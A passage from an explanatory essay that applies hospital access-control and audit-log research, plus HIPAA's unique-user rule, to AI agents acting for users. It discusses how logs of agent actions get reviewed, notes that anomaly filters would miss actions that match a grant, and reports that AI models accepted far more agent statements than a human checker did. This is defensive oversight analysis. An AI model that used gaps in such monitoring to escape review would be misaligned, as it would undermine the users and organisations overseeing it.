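These studies suggest that a hospital should fix its ordinary permissions first, so that exceptions become rare enough to check. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, concludes that permissions should follow how care is actually delivered. The same probably applies to agents. If Alice's agent must request extra authority for every other booking, nobody will examine each approval afterwards.

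### Getting someone to read it

Software can reduce the number of log entries a person has to review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) points out that a patient who asks who opened their record may get a list of strangers' names with no reasons. It proposes adding a short explanation to each entry, based on the hospital's work, such as an appointment with that doctor. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses, so reviewers could focus on the rest.

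A similar filter for agents that showed the user only the actions that didn't match a grant would miss Alice's flight to Maine, which matched its grant exactly. AI models can't yet reliably check an agent's statements against the log either. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this on 99 statements that simple rules couldn't settle, the model accepted 66, while a person checking the same statements accepted 36. For a personal agent, a short notice after each purchase, with the destination in plain words, might help more than a complete log, because Alice could then cancel while the airline still allowed it.

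### Who else can read the log

A detailed log creates its own privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it attractive to thieves. Leaving out sensitive details reduces that risk but removes evidence. A booking site could reasonably keep the minimum record for every purchase and store the full instruction elsewhere, with stricter access controls.

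Employers can also use logs to watch staff. In *An examination of large-scale electronic health records implementation in Primary Healthcare Centers*, a Saudi official said that each centre's director could monitor the system and so "knows exactly what each employee does", including how many orders they enter. The stated purpose was to detect misuse, but the same figures can measure how fast people work. A log of everything an employee asks an agent to do could reveal more, because it would include questions and abandoned drafts as well as finished work.

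The person reading a log at home may be a relative. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* reports a survey of 6,157 patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. About 3% said family, friends or someone else had demanded access to their records, and about 11% said someone had seen records they didn't want to share. If Ruth's agent kept its log in her account, anyone with her password could read what she had asked it to do. Services could reduce this risk by requiring a separate login for the log.

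### The legal duty to identify each user

The US rule behind hospitals' individual logins, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires healthcare organisations, and companies that handle their patient data, to give each user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* sets out that they must also have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing patient data, so collecting logs without examining them would not be enough.

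A shared login breaks the identification rule because two people act under one identifier. Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), guidance for the US military health system, explains that the identifier must link a user to actions taken "by or on behalf of that user".

The rule limits access to "persons or software programs" that the organisation has granted access rights. An agent can qualify as a software program, but it can't simply borrow an employee's login. Some insurers reportedly run agents under claims adjusters' logins. A health insurer that did so could breach the rule if it had never granted the agent its own access rights. The rule is less clear about whether every agent counts as a "user" who needs a unique identifier, but assigning one is the simplest way to distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's.

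The duty falls on the organisation, not the patient, so Ruth wouldn't breach this rule by giving Daniel her portal password. The hospital must also have a procedure for emergency access, so it can't solve the break-the-glass problem by abolishing exceptions.
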